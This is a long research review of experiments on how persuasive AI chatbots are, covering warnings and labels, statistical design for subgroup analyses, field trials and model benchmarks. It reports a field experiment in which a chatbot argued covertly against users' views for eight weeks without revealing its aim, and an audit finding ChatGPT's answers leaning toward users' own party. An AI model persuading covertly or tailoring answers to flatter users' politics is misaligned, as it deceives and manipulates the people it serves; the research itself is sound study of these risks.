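Discrediting AI may have some effect on persuasion. In Spearing and colleagues' first experiment the difference was tiny, but in their second, the passage discrediting AI reduced reliance by 0.25 standard deviations (p = 0.071). That is slightly more than the 0.22 by which DiGiuseppe and Robison's heavy warning changed final agreement. Only the warning's effect was significant, but the sample sizes are enough to explain this, since DiGiuseppe and Robison had over 500 people in each group and Spearing and colleagues had about 100. Correcting the article reduced reliance by 0.36 standard deviations, not significantly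 more than the passage did.

### Humans, foreigners and partisans

Other experiments changed who seemed to be talking, without warning people about it. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. Half the participants were meant to think they were talking to an AI and half to an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in the other claims by about 5. These drops did not differ significantly between the two labels.

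Not everyone believed the label. In the expert group, 45% later wrote about their partner as a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. This disbelief makes any effect of the label look smaller than it is. People might also have seen the expert as more knowledgeable and the AI as more impartial, so that the two advantages cancelled out.

Liu and colleagues introduced GPT-4o to 403 Americans as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". The chatbot then argued against each person's view on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. People trusted the Chinese chatbot's intentions and honesty less (by 0.26 standard deviations) but rated it just as competent. Attitudes moved by 10.4 points on average, and the chatbot's stated nationality made no significant difference to this shift.

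The team went further and concluded that the two labels had statistically equivalent effects, but they counted any difference of less than 0.28 standard deviations, or about 5 points, as equivalent. A Chinese label could therefore cut persuasion almost in half and still count as equivalent to an American one.

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), He, Horne and Nevo used two partisan chatbots. One drew on left-leaning news outlets and had instructions to reflect left-leaning views, and the other did the same for the right. Both also had to cite fact-checking sites where possible. The 705 participants rated their trust in political headlines, asked a chatbot about them and rated them again.

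When the chatbot gave the right verdict, trust in true headlines rose by about one point on a five-point scale and trust in false ones fell by about 0.8. The chatbot's political side did not significantly affect the fall for false headlines. For true headlines, the chatbot's side mattered when the headline was also politically distant from the participant, but only in the first experiment, in which everyone used both chatbots.

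That exception isn't trivial. In the team's regression, when a headline was four steps from a person's own politics on a seven-point scale, each step between the person and the chatbot reduced the gain in trust by about 0.1 points. A chatbot four steps away would have raised trust by about 0.4 points less than one that shared the person's politics. However, people rated the chatbots' politics after using them, so some may have placed a chatbot further from their own politics because they disliked its verdict. When the team compared the chatbots by their intended political side, the difference for true headlines was statistically significant but very small.

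The participants also followed the chatbots' incorrect verdicts. An incorrect verdict lowered trust in true headlines by about a point, as much as a correct verdict raised it. When participants chose their own chatbot in the second experiment, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. A chatbot's politics may affect whether people consult it more than whether they believe it.

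In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write messages as a Democrat, as a Republican or with no assigned voice. The messages were about vaccine mandates, deportations and whether American elections are rigged. Across 4,955 participants, messages in the voice of the reader's own party were not significantly more persuasive overall than those in the other party's voice or those with no assigned voice.

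The two exceptions were messages arguing that elections are rigged and that vaccine mandates are a bad idea, which did about 4 points better in the voice of the reader's own party than in the other party's. But GPT-4 never named the party whose voice it was using, and readers identified it correctly only 46% of the time. The experiment is therefore a better test of partisan style than of the effect of knowing which side a chatbot is on.

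### Why some warnings work and most labels don't

Sample size is part of the answer. The table shows roughly how much persuasion had to fall for the drop to be statistically significant in three of these experiments. The figures are calculated from the published test statistics, and the one for Boissin and colleagues assumes the two label groups were about the same size.

| Experiment | What differed between groups | Average change | Smallest significant cut |
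|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Warning about ChatGPT's party | 1.20 out of 4 | 14% |
| Boissin and colleagues | AI or expert | About 8 out of 100 | 31% |
| Liu and colleagues | American or Chinese | 10.4 out of 100 | 33% |

If calling a chatbot Chinese or human had cut persuasion by 28%, as the heavy warning did, these two experiments would probably not have detected it. It is unlikely that every label has an effect this large, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the labels have no effect.

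The content of the messages probably matters too. The warnings that worked gave people a reason to expect the chatbot to take a side, either because it leaned towards the other party or because someone might have told it to persuade them. The labels only identified the source. An American using a chatbot from China has to work out what its makers might want people to believe about social media, and most people probably don't bother.

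The best evidence for this comes from within DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, where the chatbot, topics and measure were the same for everyone. Persuasion was higher after the general statement, which presented bias as a flaw that designers try to correct, than after the party warnings. Spearing and colleagues' results also fit, but less closely. Their first passage was about errors and inherited biases. The second, which came closer to reducing reliance, added that malicious actors can use AI to mislead people. But the misleading article had also changed by the time the second passage was used. No experiment has yet compared a label with a warning directly.

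General trust in AI doesn't explain the pattern. Orchinik and Rand reduced persuasion with no significant fall in trust, and when Spearing and colleagues reduced trust, reliance didn't fall significantly. Someone can think AI is generally unreliable and still find a particular argument convincing, especially if they don't know enough about the topic to see what is wrong with the argument. The two results also make it less likely that trust itself is the main cause of the correlations in the conspiracy and election experiments.

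A warning that makes people argue back can protect them from manipulation, but it can also make them resist accurate corrections. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the chatbot was correcting misconceptions, so the people who got the heavy warning kept more of them. Orchinik and Rand tested only political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they note that warnings may work differently when a chatbot is correcting a factual belief.

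Warnings could also create differences between parties that have little to do with how Democrats and Republicans think. Even without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. If only Republicans heard this claim in the news, and it affected them as much as the heavy warning did, their beliefs would change by 0.86 points and Democrats' by 1.20. Party would then appear to moderate AI persuasion, but the difference could disappear once Democrats also heard that ChatGPT was biased against them.

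## How to design and read a study that splits people by prior attitude

Most of the group differences in the last three sections come from experiments that were designed to estimate an average effect. The researchers often split their samples afterwards or had only about a hundred people in the group that mattered most. A team that wants to compare opponents with supporters has to make several decisions before the first conversation, and readers can judge the result largely by those decisions.

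### Asking for opinions beforehand

Participants have to give their first rating before the conversation, but giving it could change the measured effect. Someone who has just rated a policy at 20 may want to look consistent, or may guess what the study is about.

Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) tested this worry in six studies, reported in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*. Experiments that asked for opinions both before and after the treatment tended to find the same effects as those that asked only afterwards, but with much more precision.

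Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated the comparison with 13,163 Americans and did find that asking for people's opinion first can reduce the measured effect. Three of their six experiments had the before-and-after form that AI persuasion studies use, and the team ran each of these in three samples. The effect was smaller in all nine comparisons, by 21% on average. Putting more questions between the two ratings did not lessen the reduction.

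Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking about people's attitudes before the persuasion attempt in most cases. In those nine comparisons, asking first cut the standard error by a median of 41%, as much as nearly tripling the sample would. A study that splits people by prior attitude has to ask first anyway, but its estimated effects may be about a fifth too small for people who weren't asked beforehand.

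Comparing opponents with supporters is still fair if the shrinkage is the same for everyone, but the shrinkage may vary. If people with strong views remember their first answer better and stick to it, asking first would make them look harder to persuade than they are. Asking in a separate survey some days earlier, as Guess and Coppock did, should make the first answer harder to remember.

### Groups, random assignment and contrasts

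The team should next write down its groups and cut-offs, ideally in a public preregistration. In the Massachusetts ballot experiment, for example, Lin and colleagues set their cut-offs at 20 and 80 before assigning anyone to a chatbot.

In stratified randomisation, the survey software first groups people by prior attitude, then randomly assigns half of each group to the persuasive chatbot and half to the control. Ordinary random assignment would split 40 strong opponents 26 to 14 or more unevenly about 8% of the time, but a 26–14 split makes the standard error only 5% larger than an even split would. The main benefit of stratifying is probably that the team has to define its groups before seeing any results.

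Rare groups need deliberate recruitment, because even a large sample can include very few of their members. *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (Von Hippel and Schuetze, 2025) describes a study which reported that black teachers were more likely to place black children in gifted programmes. The sample had about 6,000 children, but only about ten were black children whom black teachers had placed in such a programme. The result did not replicate in a later sample.

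Researchers who over-recruit a rare group have to weight each group's effect by its share of the population to estimate the average effect, which makes that average less precise. If strong opponents are a tenth of the population but half of the sample, the standard error of the reweighted average is 28% larger than with ordinary recruitment. A team with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a more precise average and a more precise comparison between groups.

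Every group also needs the same comparison, unlike in the ballot experiment. It is usually best to compare one persuasive chatbot with one neutral conversation, even for strong supporters who already agree with the chatbot.

### Why later answers cannot define the groups

Suppose a chatbot argues for a policy and changes nobody's mind. Half the participants support the policy and rate it at 70, and the other half oppose it and rate it at 30. Afterwards, a researcher asks whether the chatbot seemed trustworthy. Because it argued for the policy, 80% of supporters and 20% of opponents say yes. In the control group, which chatted about cats, half of the supporters and half of the opponents say yes.

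Among people who call the chatbot trustworthy, average support is now 62 in the treatment group and 50 in the control group. Among everyone else, it is 38 in the treatment group and 50 in the control group. A chatbot with no effect therefore appears to raise support by 12 points among people who trust it and lower it by 12 points among people who don't. Adjusting for first ratings would remove this error here, but not in a case where trust depends on something the researcher didn't measure.

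Jordan and colleagues warned readers about a split of this kind in their own study, which separated people who could correctly say whether their answer had changed from people who could not. Asking for people's answers before treatment seemed to shrink effects by 54% among those who could and by only 2% among those who could not. But treated people misjudged their own change more often than control participants (34% against 29%), so treated and control people within each group were no longer alike.

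Excluding participants based on what they do after treatment carries the same risk. Liu and colleagues excluded 40 of 443 participants because they could not recall the chatbot's name or country after the conversation. If one label was easier to remember, the people remaining in the American-chatbot and Chinese-chatbot groups differ slightly. The distortion is probably small with so few exclusions, but preregistering the rule, as the team did, doesn't remove it.

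### How many people a comparison of groups needs

The average effect is the difference between two means. Suppose n people are divided into two equal arms, and answers within each arm have a standard deviation of σ. Each mean then has variance σ²/(n/2). The difference between the means has variance 4σ²/n, so its standard error is

2σ/√n

Now divide the sample into two equal-sized groups and estimate the effect in each. Each estimate rests on half as many people, so its variance doubles to 8σ²/n. Subtracting one effect from the other adds the two variances, which gives 16σ²/n and a standard error of

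4σ/√n

When a study splits its sample into two equal groups by prior attitude, the standard error of the difference between the groups' effects is twice that of the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes 4 times as many people as detecting the average effect itself. Detecting a difference half as large takes 16 times as many.

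The table applies this to a study that compares equal numbers of people who trust AI and people who don't, using a chatbot with an average effect of 6 points. It assumes a standard deviation of 25 and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Effects in the two groups | Difference | People needed | People needed if prior attitude explains 94% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 0 | 12 | 545 | 33 |
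| 9 and 3 | 6 | 2,180 | 131 |
| 7.5 and 4.5 | 3 | 8,720 | 523 |
| 6.6 and 5.4 | 1.2 | 54,500 | 3,270 |

Detecting the average effect also takes 545 people, the same as the top row. If a chatbot works on half the participants and has no effect on the other half, the difference between the halves is twice the average effect, which makes up for the doubled standard error. An experiment that can comfortably detect its average effect would therefore usually also detect this difference. But it could easily miss a smaller one, such as one half moving 40% less than the other, as in the third row.

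*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), a statistics blog post, includes an example of a study with an 80% chance of detecting its average effect. If the true difference in effect between two groups is half as large as the average effect, the study has about an 11% chance of detecting that difference. Any statistically significant estimate in the right direction would also be at least 2.8 times the true difference.

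The same arithmetic may explain why Clifford and colleagues did not find that asking people's attitudes beforehand shrinks the measured effect. If asking first shrank the effect by 20%, the difference to detect would be a fifth as large as the effect itself. Even with the extra precision from prior ratings, detecting that difference would take about 60 times as many people as detecting the effect.

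A study needs more people when its groups are unequal in size. If strong opponents are a tenth of the sample, comparing them with everyone else takes 2.8 times as many people as comparing two halves. Answers can also vary more within one group than another. In the ballot experiment, the 9.3-point difference between strong opponents and strong supporters was only borderline significant. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, the team would have needed about 320 more people in the same proportions, but only about 140 more if all of them had been strong opponents.

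### How a dominant prior helps

The required samples in the last column of the table are much smaller because the analysis controls for first ratings. If those ratings explain 94% of the variance in final ratings, only 6% remains as noise, so the required sample falls to 6% of what it would be without that control.

In the American election experiment, Lin and colleagues found a 2.9-point gap between the two chatbots, with a standard error of 0.44. Without the first ratings, the standard error would have been about 1.8, and the same gap would not have been statistically significant. Matching the original precision without them would have taken about 37,000 people instead of 2,306.

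The near-perfect match between first and final answers made it possible to detect the chatbots' small effect, even though people cite that match to argue that chatbots hardly matter. Controlling for the prior doesn't change the ratios of 4 and 16, because it shrinks both standard errors by the same proportion.

### Many tests, median splits and straight lines

Researchers often have ten or twenty traits on file and can test them all. If none of them matters, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95ᵏ for k independent tests. That is 23% for five tests, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. (Von Hippel and Schuetze print 50% for ten, but their own formula gives 40%.)

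Low power makes this worse, because real differences then reach significance hardly more often than nonexistent ones. Von Hippel and Schuetze cite an estimate that the median psychology study has an 18% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations. If researchers test five false interactions for every true one at that power, 58% of their significant findings will be false. In large replication projects, about one in five interactions held up, compared with half of average effects.

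The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, the results for strength and importance of belief had p-values of 0.022 and 0.025. Correcting for two tests makes them 0.044 and 0.05, and correcting for three would leave neither significant. The number of tests has to include any that researchers ran but did not report, which is another reason to preregister every test.

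Researchers sometimes claim that an effect differs between subgroups without testing the difference. In a well-known experiment in Tennessee schools, small classes raised reading scores by 0.31 standard deviations among black children and by 0.15 among white children, and many researchers concluded that black children benefited more. But when von Hippel and Schuetze tested the difference, it was not significant (p = 0.12). The mistake is even more tempting when the effect is significant in only one group, which can happen just because the other group is smaller.

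Median splits, which divide a sample into the upper and lower half on some trait, give researchers another way to get a statistically significant result. A post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes a hypothetical researcher who lowers an interaction's p-value from 0.14 to 0.048 with a median split on the age of participants' fathers. Even when used honestly, a median split wastes information. If the median is 50, it groups someone who scores 51 with someone who scores 100 rather than with someone who scores 49. If the prior has a bell-shaped distribution and the effect changes steadily with it, the split loses as much precision as throwing away about a third of the sample.

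Keeping the full scale avoids this, but the usual interaction term then assumes that the effect changes at a constant rate as prior attitude changes. Suppose a chatbot moves opponents by 4 points, undecided people by 10 and supporters by 4. The average is 6 and d is zero, as in experiment A from the first section, where everyone moved by 6. Only separate estimates for low, middle and high priors would distinguish the two cases. The conspiracy experiments found a curved pattern of roughly this kind for strength of belief.

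### What a causal forest does

A causal forest automates the search for groups. It consists of many decision trees, and a program builds each one as follows.

1. It draws a random part of the sample and divides it in two.
2. In the first half, it tries out traits and cut-offs, such as under or over 40, and keeps the split that makes the treatment effects on the two sides differ most.
3. It splits each side again in the same way until the groups are small.
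4. It uses the second half to estimate the effect in each final group.

Without the second half, the program would pick groups in which the effect looked large by chance, then report that chance result as a finding. After thousands of trees, the estimate for any one person depends mostly on participants who often ended up in the same final group as that person. As a further safeguard, Lin and colleagues estimated effects on people they had kept out of the training data altogether.

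Variable importance, the split-based score that ranked trust in AI first in Canada, is easy to overinterpret. Lin and colleagues called a trait important if its score was above the average for all traits. Unless all the scores are identical, at least one trait will pass that test, even if the persuasive effect is the same for everyone. The score also doesn't show whether the effect rises or falls with the trait, so readers need a separate plot for that.

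Similar traits also share splits, so each can rank lower than it would alone. The Canadian list included candidate preference, political orientation, social conservatism, economic conservatism and warmth towards each of the two parties. Because these six overlap so much, each could rank below trust in AI even if politics as a whole mattered more.

Forests also have the sample-size problem. The Canadian study had 766 people for both training and testing its forest. If half of them were used for testing, the effect would have had to differ by about 7 points between two equal-sized groups to be significant, when the average gap between the chatbots was 10 points. A good test of any forest is to rank the held-out participants by predicted effect, then check whether the difference between treatment and control is larger in the upper half.

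### What a null interaction permits one to say

An interaction that isn't significant may mean that the groups respond alike or that the study was too small. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, demonstrate the second possibility with data from Clifford and colleagues. Participants had rated government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order, and a standard test found no sign that the order affected the difference between the two ratings. Liu and Zhang then added an order effect by subtracting 0.2 points from one group's second answers, on a three-point scale. The test still didn't detect an order effect, although 0.2 points was large compared with the difference between the two wordings, which was only about 0.28 points.

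To claim that two groups respond alike, researchers need to set equivalence bounds, which mark the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. They then test whether the difference between the groups lies within those bounds. At the usual 5% level, the test is passed if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference falls inside the bounds.

In the Canadian election experiment, the equivalence bound could be 5 points, half the average gap between the chatbots. The gap differed by 2.2 points (90% interval −2.2 to 6.6) between voters one standard deviation on the Carney side and those one standard deviation on the Poilievre side. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also extends past 5, so the data don't show that the two sides are equivalent. They do rule out a difference as large as the 10-point average gap.

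The equivalence bounds should be based on the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Liu and colleagues instead used the smallest effect that their study of chatbot nationality could reliably detect. With that method, a smaller study gets wider bounds, so larger differences can count as equivalent. Even with those bounds, their samples were too small to establish equivalence within each of the two topics.

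### Checks for a reader

- Did the researchers measure the trait before the conversation, and did they keep everyone in the analysis regardless of what happened afterwards?
- Did they choose the groups and cut-offs before seeing the results? How many other traits did they test?
- Is there a test of the difference between the groups, or just one effect that is significant and another that isn't?
- How many people are in the smallest group, counting treatment and control separately?
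- Did every group get the same persuasive message and the same control?
- Could a ceiling effect or an assumed straight line have produced the pattern?
- If the study found no difference, how large a difference does the confidence interval still allow?

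## Field evidence on who meets persuasive AI

The experiments in the earlier sections paid people to talk with a persuasive chatbot, so they can't show who would do so without pay. Someone who finds economic policy boring may never bring it up with a chatbot, and someone who dislikes a candidate may delete that candidate's texts unread. Neither would receive the message in Zaller's sense.

### A chatbot that quietly disagreed for eight weeks

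*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group had a custom-built chatbot that argued against each person's prior view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without making its aim obvious. The second and third groups had an unmodified chatbot, but the third also had a single openly persuasive conversation afterward.

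Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no policy question, the hidden persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

If the groups were about the same size, the 95% interval around the smaller estimate would run from roughly −0.05 to 0.12, or be somewhat narrower after adjusting for first ratings. So it is unclear whether the hidden persuasion had any effect, but the gap between it and the open conversation is too large to be due to chance.

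Strong prior attitudes alone can't explain the gap either, because the open conversation shifted views in a group with the same mix of initial opinions.

The 21 points are surprisingly large for a shift of 0.36 standard deviations. If attitudes followed a bell curve and everyone moved equally far, at most about 14% of people would cross any given point on the scale. Many participants may have started close to the midpoint, or some may have changed sides completely while others hardly moved.

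### Why the hidden effect was so small

The topic may seldom have come up, the hidden arguments may have been weaker, or people may have resisted them more. Very different combinations of these could produce the same average. If a hidden conversation worked as well as an open one, an overall effect of 0.034 would mean that only about 9% of users had a hidden conversation. If every user had one, each must have been about a tenth as effective as an open conversation.

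A chatbot that hides its aim could plausibly make weaker arguments, because it has to fit its case into an answer to something else. *Just the facts* gives an idea of how much this could matter. Belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 11.6 points when the chatbot could give facts and counterarguments but had no instruction to persuade. It fell by only 3.8 points when the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Halving the length of the conversation made no detectable difference, so short replies would not reduce persuasion much as long as they contained facts.

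If the hidden arguments were as weak as the ones without facts, the effect of a conversation would fall by two thirds, from 0.36 to about 0.12. An average effect of 0.034 would still mean that only 29% of users had a conversation. This assumes that results on conspiracy theories carry over to economic policy, which they may not.

There is less reason to think that people resisted hidden persuasion more than open persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive, while in *Just the facts* the same kind of notice made no detectable difference. If anything, hiding the intent should make a chatbot more persuasive. People may have skimmed past arguments they hadn't asked for, but such inattention has little to do with how strongly they held their views.

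Some of the effect may also have worn off. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that a chatbot's effect on attitudes to immigration fell from 0.36 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale within five weeks. If hidden arguments faded at that rate, those from the first weeks would have lost nearly half their effect by the end of the experiment. That is far too little to explain a tenfold difference, so the main reason is probably that the policy rarely came up in conversation, though only a count of how often it did could confirm this.

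### What it costs to start a conversation

A campaign that doesn't control a popular chatbot has to get people to talk to its own. In surveys by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot was about as persuasive as a human advocate's video or a real campaign advertisement, and the results were similar among people who had initially opposed the position. They then tested how hard it is to recruit people for conversations outside a survey.

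The first advertisements on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, invited people to chat and cost $3.68 per conversation, including the cost of running the model. A second advertisement offered $1 for a conversation and brought the total down to $2.64. Recruiting through Prolific cost $2.39.

The second advertisement reached 8,253 users, of whom 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 wrote at least two. The last figure has been widely repeated. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, presents it as only 73 of 8,000 people being willing to discuss politics with an AI. Nearly all the others saw an advertisement in a feed and kept scrolling, as people do with most advertisements, which isn't quite the same as refusing. The 0.9% response rate is a fair estimate of how many conversations such an advertisement produces, but a poor estimate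 of how many people would talk politics with an AI in other circumstances. It also doesn't show whether supporters or opponents were more likely to respond.

Chen and colleagues used these costs to estimate a price per persuaded voter, assuming that each conversation has the 5-percentage-point effect they measured about a month after the survey. They estimated $48 to $74, compared with $100 for YouTube video advertisements. Chatbots therefore look cheaper, but this depends heavily on another assumption.

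Survey participants have to watch an advertisement that they could ignore at home. The team asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an advertisement's survey effect would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The team used 1% for advertisements and 100% for chatbots. The table instead applies the same shares to both, using the chatbot conversations that cost $2.64.

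| Share of the survey effect that remains | Cost per persuaded voter, advertisement | Cost per persuaded voter, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $53 |
| 14% | $7 | $377 |
| 1% | $100 | $5,280 |

If chatbots and advertisements keep the same share of their effect, chatbots cost 53 times as much. Chatbots should keep a larger share, since a person who types replies is paying attention. But if advertisements keep the 14% that the median expert expected, they cost $7 per voter, and chatbots cost more than that even if they keep their full effect. Chen and colleagues noticed from the transcripts that people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage than people on Prolific, so chatbots probably keep less than their full effect.

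Chen, Kalla and Le found in 2026 that the latest models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, but even doubling a chatbot's persuasiveness would only halve the price in the last column.

Scale is a separate problem. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the $1 advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Conversations with every active American user of Prolific would produce about 5,500 votes.

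### Willingness to talk with the other side

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked people how they would feel about such a conversation. In the United States and Britain, 1,800 participants per country named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to talk. The campaign would use either a human or a chatbot, and its stated aim was either to inform or to persuade.

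Average willingness to take part was 3.58 out of 7 in the United States and 3.80 in Britain, slightly below the midpoint of 4. Whether the partner was a human or a chatbot made almost no difference (0.02 points in the United States and −0.03 in Britain), and the intervals rule out an effect much larger than 0.2 points in either direction. An openly persuasive aim lowered willingness by about 0.2 points in both countries, though the drop was statistically significant only in Britain.

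People thought worse of campaigns that used a chatbot, which reply counts alone would not show. They rated contact from a chatbot more than half a point less acceptable than contact from a human, judged the organisation behind it about half a point more harshly, and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future.

Two traits may affect who would agree to talk to a chatbot. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to a chatbot than to a human, perhaps because it is less awkward to disagree with a machine. In the United States, people who saw AI as risky were relatively less willing to talk to one. Neither result was significant in the other country. The study made 36 such comparisons (three traits, six outcomes and two countries), and about two would be significant by chance.

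This only weakly supports the idea that prior attitudes decide who has a persuasive conversation. Every campaign in the study disagreed with the participant, so there is no comparison with a campaign on the participant's own side. Participants were also answering about an imagined conversation, and people who take surveys for money may be unusually ready to talk. He, Horne and Nevo's second experiment provides better evidence that people prefer a chatbot from their own side. Participants picked a chatbot for checking headlines, and most liberals and conservatives picked the one that shared their politics.

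### ChatGPT's answers lean towards the user

Prior attitudes can also affect what a chatbot tells people. Chatbots such as ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations and adapt their answers to them. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) tested how this affects political answers. The project, based at Princeton University, recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections.

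Participants installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own ChatGPT accounts, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living matters most to you. It sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no information about which answers had used memory.

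With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party, or just under a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting, both with memory on. The rest of the lean seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. These results are preliminary and, according to the project, may change.

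A move towards the user's party can make an answer either more balanced or more one-sided. One Republican asked about the Senate race in Ohio and got an answer rated −1.5 (leaning Democratic) with memory off and 0 (neutral) with memory on. For a Democrat in Michigan, the rating went from 0 to −3, and the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate.

Answers may vary more between users in practice than the average suggests, because the researchers wrote the questions, and people who write their own will often reveal their views. ChatGPT can also often see a user's name and rough location, even with memory off. But the audit measured only answers, so it can't show that the lean changed anyone's mind.

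In many of the persuasion experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to argue against the participant's view. In the audit, ChatGPT instead moved slightly towards what the user already thought. If such answers strengthen users' existing views, the average change in opinion can hide the effect. Suppose supporters of a policy start at 80 and opponents at 20, in equal numbers, and a chatbot moves each group two points further in its own direction. The gap between them grows from 60 to 64 points, but average opinion stays at 50, so an experiment that reported only the average change in support would find no effect.

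### Is persuasion missing from the real world?

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, a blog post from two weeks after the midterms, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI persuasion's success in experiments has not carried over to real politics. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of this. They lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli reasons that if AI messages had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls.

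Some campaigns also used chatbots to text voters. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) describes one used by Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who is "pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel listened to. These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, but one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

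Tadepalli's last main example is foreign propaganda. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The election results are the weakest part of this argument. Advertisements made with AI are not comparable to the experiments, where the large effects came from conversations. The texting campaigns did involve conversations, but only 1.7% of voters replied. Even if every one of them moved by the 5 points that Chen and colleagues measured after a month, average support among targeted voters would rise by less than 0.1 points. That is too small to detect in an election where the polls were off by four points. Chatbots could therefore be as persuasive as they are in experiments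 without visibly changing the results.

The low reply rate and the failed propaganda are better evidence, but only about exposure. They show that few people paid attention, but they don't show that those who did were hard to persuade. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the difficult one.

Tadepalli also suggests that people who volunteer for experiments don't hold their beliefs very strongly. That may be true on average, but the strong opponents of legal psychedelics in Massachusetts still moved by about 15 points. People with equally firm views who would never join a study might respond differently.

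The main reply to Tadepalli is that exposure is low now but could rise. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, including about politics, and that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. These people don't need an advertisement to draw them into a conversation. In surveys cited by the Algorithms+Elections Project, the share of American adults who have used AI for election information ranges from 8% to 40%, depending on the question, and 65% at least sometimes see AI summaries in search results.

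Kalla's experiment counts against this reply because its participants had a chatbot for eight weeks and their views hardly changed. Using a chatbot often is evidently not the same as hearing its arguments on a particular policy. But the experiment covered only one economic policy, and a company or government that controlled a popular chatbot could push its views on many topics at once. Even a one-point shift can decide a close election, although a chatbot that promoted one party would have to win those votes from people who didn't already support that party. If half its users already supported the party, a one-point effect on the others would add only half a point overall.

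How much the effect could grow depends on why it was so small. If the policy rarely came up, hidden persuasion should become more effective as people discuss politics with chatbots more often. If the policy came up often but people ignored the arguments, more conversations would increase the effect much less, and the chatbot would need better arguments or a way to make people pay attention.

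## What average-effect benchmarks tell a risk assessor

Field experiments like Kalla's take months, and AI companies release new models more often than that. Anyone who has to judge a new model quickly will mostly have to rely on average-effect benchmarks, which score or rank models by the mean opinion change they cause in a sample. These scores are fairly good evidence about which of two models is more persuasive, but much weaker evidence about how much harm either would do, because harm also depends on who encounters the model and what they do afterwards.

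### What three benchmarks average over

In 2026, Chen and colleagues compared seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. The topics were a $15 federal minimum wage and in-state college tuition for immigrants in the country illegally. In the first experiment, every chatbot argued for the tuition policy or against the minimum wage, whatever the participant already thought. On the team's yes-or-no measure, the chatbots moved opinion on tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. They moved opinion on the minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with about 6 for a campaign advertisement from an earlier study.

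The second experiment used four models, and each chatbot argued against the participant's view. The table shows the effects in percentage points towards the chatbot's side.

| Model | Average | Tuition opponents | Tuition supporters | Minimum wage opponents | Minimum wage supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 31.4 | 7.1 | 20.1 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 22.5 | 9.1 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
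| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 25.2 | 5.2 | 15.2 | 13.4 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 19.1 | 4.9 | 13.3 | 10.2 |

The average column is almost exactly the simple mean of the other four, because the team's pooling method gives groups nearly equal weight when their effects differ a lot. Opponents of a higher minimum wage therefore count about as much as supporters, although the standard errors suggest that the sample contained far fewer of them. This weighting is defensible, but the resulting average doesn't represent the sample or the American public.

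On tuition, Grok 4 scored 18.8 points in the first experiment and 12.0 in the second. This drop probably has little to do with the model. In the first experiment it argued only for the policy, while half of the second score is based on its attempts to turn supporters against the policy, which moved them by only 4.9 points.

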